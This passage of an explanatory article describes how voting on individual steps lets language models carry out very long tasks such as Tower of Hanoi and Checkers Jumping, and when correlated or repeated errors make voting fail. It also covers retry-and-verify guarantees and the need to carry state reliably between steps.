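*k* ≈ ln(*s* / *δ*) / ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A less accurate model needs a larger lead. When *p* is 0.9, each vote added to the lead makes a wrong decision only 9 times rarer, and a 95% chance of solving the puzzle requires a lead of 8 votes.

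Each step takes about *k* / (2*p* − 1) votes. When *p* is 0.99 and *k* is 4, this is about 4.1 votes per step, or about 4.3 million replies for the whole puzzle. The total number of replies therefore grows in proportion to *s* × ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

### The cost of several moves per call

If each call has to produce *m* moves, the *pⁿ* rule applies within every reply. With *p* at 0.99, a reply with 1,000 moves is completely right only about once in 23,000 times. The right sequence could still win the vote, because the wrong ones would nearly all differ from each other. But the software would have to generate about 23,000 replies, each with 1,000 moves, for every vote the right sequence received. According to Meyerson and colleagues' approximation, the total cost is proportional to

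*s* × *k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (2*p* − 1)).

This cost grows exponentially with *m*. Ignoring small changes in *k*, it is about 23,000 times as high with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

The formula gives less reason to prefer one move per call over a few. The predicted cost is only about 10% higher with 10 moves per call than with one, and the formula leaves out the cost of repeating the instructions in every prompt. A system that produced several moves per call might therefore be cheaper in practice, provided the model stayed as accurate.

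### Choosing the model and running the puzzle

Meyerson and colleagues first tested various models on a random sample of single steps. They could do this easily because the correct move is known at every step. The error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, which suggested that a larger puzzle would have more steps but not harder ones.

They then estimated how much it would cost to use each model for a 95% chance of a flawless solution. Of the proprietary models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. But gpt-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, was by far the cheapest for the whole task, with *k* = 3. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the researchers found its hosting service less reliable.

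According to the formula, a lead of three votes gives at least a 95% chance of success if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36% of steps. In the full run, replies shorter than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in 1,000, which would give about a 99.9% chance of success. Longer replies were wrong about once in ten.

Most steps needed only three votes. After that, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts. Even a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes would have produced a perfect solution. The researchers report only one full run, so the 95% remains a projection, but that run includes votes on more than a million steps.

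### Errors that repeat on the same step

Voting can remove a mistake only if other replies to the same step are usually right. To check whether errors repeat on the same step, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 steps. No step was wrong both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain about 10 errors, so it is unlikely that most errors repeat. But a test of this size could easily miss a problem that affects one step in 100,000.

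The full run had 100 times as many steps and contained repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when the software discarded both kinds. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, so the main benefit was fewer repeated errors on the same step.

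Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The third peg held disks 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, listed from bottom to top. The correct move was to take disk 2 off this peg. In both wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read the list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

These two replies contained the same wrong move, but one put 13 first in the list and the other put it last. Because the software required exact matches, it counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and its lead grew as the researchers sampled more replies. If all the mistaken replies had listed the disks in the same order, the right answer's lead would have been smaller.

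Apart from a few such steps, Tower of Hanoi is well suited to voting. Raju and Netrapalli had models list the opening moves of a 10-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks. The results fitted their formula for small random errors that accumulate. Voting works best against random errors because the same one is unlikely to appear in most replies.

### A puzzle with a few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) showed that the same approach can fail on a much shorter puzzle. Checkers Jumping uses a row of cells with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The aim is to swap the two sides, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. With one of each, the row changes from R _ B to _ R B, then to B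 R _ and then to B _ R.

Pushkin and Abbe also put the strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time. This worked much better than letting the model make as many moves as it could and then restarting it from the latest board. Both methods keep the context short, so the benefit seems to come from separating the steps as well as from the shorter context.

On most steps, the models were almost never wrong. But in Checkers Jumping with at least 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few steps. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate stayed below 8% on every step.

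The models usually chose the right move in Checkers Jumping but wrote the new board incorrectly. When a red checker joined a long red row, o4-mini often left one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long blue row. In Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the disks easier to track. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the checkers or the cells.

A program could also count the checkers and discard any board with too many or too few, much as MAKER does with the disks. That might solve most of the problem in this puzzle, but it would not help in a task where a wrong value looks as plausible as the right one.

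### When more votes make things worse

Suppose the model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Then (1 − *p*) / *p* is 1.5, and the right answer's chance of winning falls as the required lead grows:

| Required lead, *k* | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.7% |

High average accuracy can hide such steps. Suppose a puzzle has 195 steps, and the model is right 99.9% of the time on 192 of them but only 40% of the time on the other three. Its average step accuracy is 99%. With *k* = 3, the formula for equally difficult steps gives a 99.98% chance of success. But the right answer has only about a 23% chance of winning the vote on each hard step, and it has to win all three, so the real chance of success is about 0.23³, or 1.2%.

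Voting can still work when accuracy is below 50%, as long as the right answer is the most common one on every step. If 40% of replies are right and the wrong ones are split evenly between two answers, each wrong answer gets 30% of the votes, and the right answer usually wins.

The same problem affects votes on complete answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting on five samples scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.0% for a single model. The paper attributes the lower score to the model being right less than half the time on many of the problems. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems.

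Using several different models may help less than one would hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains even with an unlimited number of voters. If each voter is wrong with probability Φ(−*c*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the majority is wrong with probability

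Φ(−*c* / √*ρ*).

Here *ρ* measures how strongly the voters' errors are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. For voters that are right 80% of the time, *c* is about 0.84. Most measured correlations between open models from different families were between 0.24 and 0.85. At those values, the majority would be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

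### Looking several moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbe's method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context on the steps where its answers disagree. For each move, the software does the following:

1. It samples a number of separate one-move replies, normally as many as there are checkers of each colour. If they all agree, it accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model for sequences of eight moves. Some start from the current board and others from boards one or two moves earlier, so the sequences overlap.
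3. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote for the answer it gives at the current step.
4. It continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

Writing further ahead can expose a mistake, because a wrong board may lead to a contradiction a few moves later. The model can then correct its first move in the same reply.

Starting earlier also helped GPT-5.2 get past its hardest step in the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour. When it started at that step, it was right 50% of the time. When it started one move earlier, it reached the correct board after the hard step 74% of the time, and when it started two or three moves earlier, it always did.

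The 74% figure also shows why it helps to discard contradictory sequences. The model got the earlier move right 74% of the time too, so nearly all the failures must have happened at that move. Once the software has accepted the correct earlier move, it can discard the sequences that got that move wrong, and nearly all the rest should get the hard step right.

A correct history can therefore improve accuracy, just as earlier wrong totals lowered it in the running sum. Models don't get this benefit when each call contains only the current position. But a correct history doesn't always help, since models succeeded less often on the larger puzzle when the researchers had them solve a tiny version first in the same reply.

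Pushkin and Abbe removed parts of LEAD one at a time to see which ones mattered. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle after each removal, when the sequences could start from up to three different boards.

| Version of LEAD | 12 of each colour | 13 of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 56% | 84% |
| sequences stop at the current step | 36% | 24% |
| no sequences discarded | 52% | 80% |
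| sequences start only from the current board | 4% | 0% |

The overlapping sequences helped most. Looking ahead only from the current board hardly helped, perhaps because the model still had to begin with the hard step.

LEAD reduces the chance of accepting a wrong move, but it cannot undo one. Once the software accepts a wrong move, it discards the sequences that correct the move and keeps those that repeat it.

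### Results on Checkers Jumping

The main results compare single replies, MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three, and LEAD. All three methods start from separate one-move calls.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Single replies | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
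| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate is 20% with 13 checkers, 100% with 14, 0% with 15 and 96% with 16. This pattern suggests that some sizes contain a step that the model usually gets wrong. If every step had the same small chance of error, the success rate would fall steadily as the puzzle got longer.

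LEAD matched or beat voting in every case except Qwen with 14 checkers of each colour, where voting solved every puzzle and LEAD solved 84%. This may be because LEAD accepts a unanimous first round without looking ahead, but the results do not establish that.

Unanimous wrong answers were a serious problem in the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 replies will all agree on it about 42% of the time. Pushkin and Abbe expected almost no successes with the normal settings, so for these two puzzles they drew 70 replies in the first round from a pool prepared for each step. With 70 replies, the chance that all of them give that wrong answer falls to about 3%. The success rates of 80% and 60% therefore depend on an adjustment they made after studying the models' errors on each step.

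LEAD also uses far more tokens than voting. With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. With 17 checkers and the larger first round, GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million, compared with 2.1 million for voting. Using as many tokens on ordinary voting would probably not have helped, because requiring a larger lead in votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win on a step that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

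### When an accepted result is safe to reuse

Voting is one way to decide whether to keep an intermediate value. Liu and colleagues studied a more general procedure, in which a system generates a result, checks it and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise, the system tries again from the last result it kept, stopping after *R* rejections in a row.

Suppose all the results kept so far are correct. Let *ρ* be the highest chance that the check rejects the next attempt, and *α* the highest chance that a result it accepts is wrong. The probability that all *N* steps are completed correctly is then at least

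((1 − *ρᴿ*) × (1 − *α*))ᴺ.

A larger *R* makes the system less likely to run out of attempts but does not change *α*. If the check accepts a certain kind of wrong value, trying again only gives more chances to produce something that passes. With *α* at 1%, the guarantee for 100 steps cannot exceed 37%, however many attempts the system has.

To guarantee success with probability 1 − *δ*, the error rate among accepted results must satisfy

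*α* < 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*N*).

For a 95% guarantee on a 100-step task, this means that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 accepted results may be wrong. For the 20-disk puzzle, the limit is about 1 in 20 million. Voting can meet this limit when errors are independent. With *p* at 0.999 and *k* at 3, it accepts a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. On a step where the model is usually wrong, voting's error rate is far above the limit.

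An ordinary verifier may not be reliable enough even for a fairly short calculation. In the earlier example, the solver had a 1% error rate and the verifier caught 80% of errors, so about 0.2% of accepted results are wrong after retries. The chance that all 100 steps are right is then about 81%, compared with 37% without the verifier. These are worst-case guarantees, and a system that can repair an accepted error later may do better.

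The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The limit on *α* must hold at every step that follows correct results, including the hardest one. A good average is not enough.
- Attempts at the same step must be independent and have the same chance of success. Telling the model why its last attempt failed may be useful, but it breaks this assumption.
- Everything that the system passes on must be correct. If it checks only a number but also passes on the reasoning behind it, unchecked mistakes can come along.
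- The system must stop when it runs out of attempts. Otherwise it may continue from a result that never passed the check.

Retries need not add much computation. In Liu and colleagues' example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the guaranteed success rate is over 95.6%. The system may need as many as 1,200 attempts, but it needs fewer than 200 on average.

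The expected computation per step is roughly the computation for one attempt, including the check, divided by the chance that the attempt passes. A stricter check can increase this in two ways, by taking longer to run and by rejecting more correct results. Expected computation can also rise after the check accepts a wrong result, because almost no attempts may pass at the next step. The limit on attempts keeps the system from getting stuck there.

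Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test these guarantees. Some used pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem in 36.2% of cases when the prompt had no information about the first problem, and in 57.2% when it included an answer to the first. The second problem did not depend on that answer, so the different instructions in the two prompts may explain much of the gain.

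### What a task must provide

All these methods need a task whose current state can be described briefly and completely enough to pass from step to step. A list of disks is enough for Tower of Hanoi. A long proof or financial analysis may depend on an assumption made many pages earlier, which a short summary could leave out.

The system must also protect the state as it moves between steps. Pai and Xian (2026) found this in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* using MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The calculation took 196 calls, and one copy of the model gpt-oss-120b had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. Another copy did the arithmetic, with a vote among three replies.

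The vote removed most arithmetic errors, but the model carrying the numbers still copied some numbers wrongly or put them in the wrong order. Correcting every arithmetic result did not fix the runs where this happened. In MAKER, the new position is part of the answer chosen by vote, and a program passes it to the next call, so a similar copying error would have to win a vote before it reached that call.

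Some failures also recurred at the same place in the MD5 experiment, where seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. Even when ordinary programs did all the arithmetic, only 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash with one provider's service were correct. Another 71 runs produced no hash, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Software can easily check whether two moves match, but two correct paragraphs of a report will rarely have the same wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether such answers mean the same thing. The model's mistakes could then affect the vote.

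Finally, someone has to find suitable steps before models can vote on them. In Tower of Hanoi, anyone who knows the strategy could write a short program that solves the puzzle exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle only to test how reliably models carry out instructions. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had gpt-4.1-mini divide the problems into smaller ones and vote on both the divisions and the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers.
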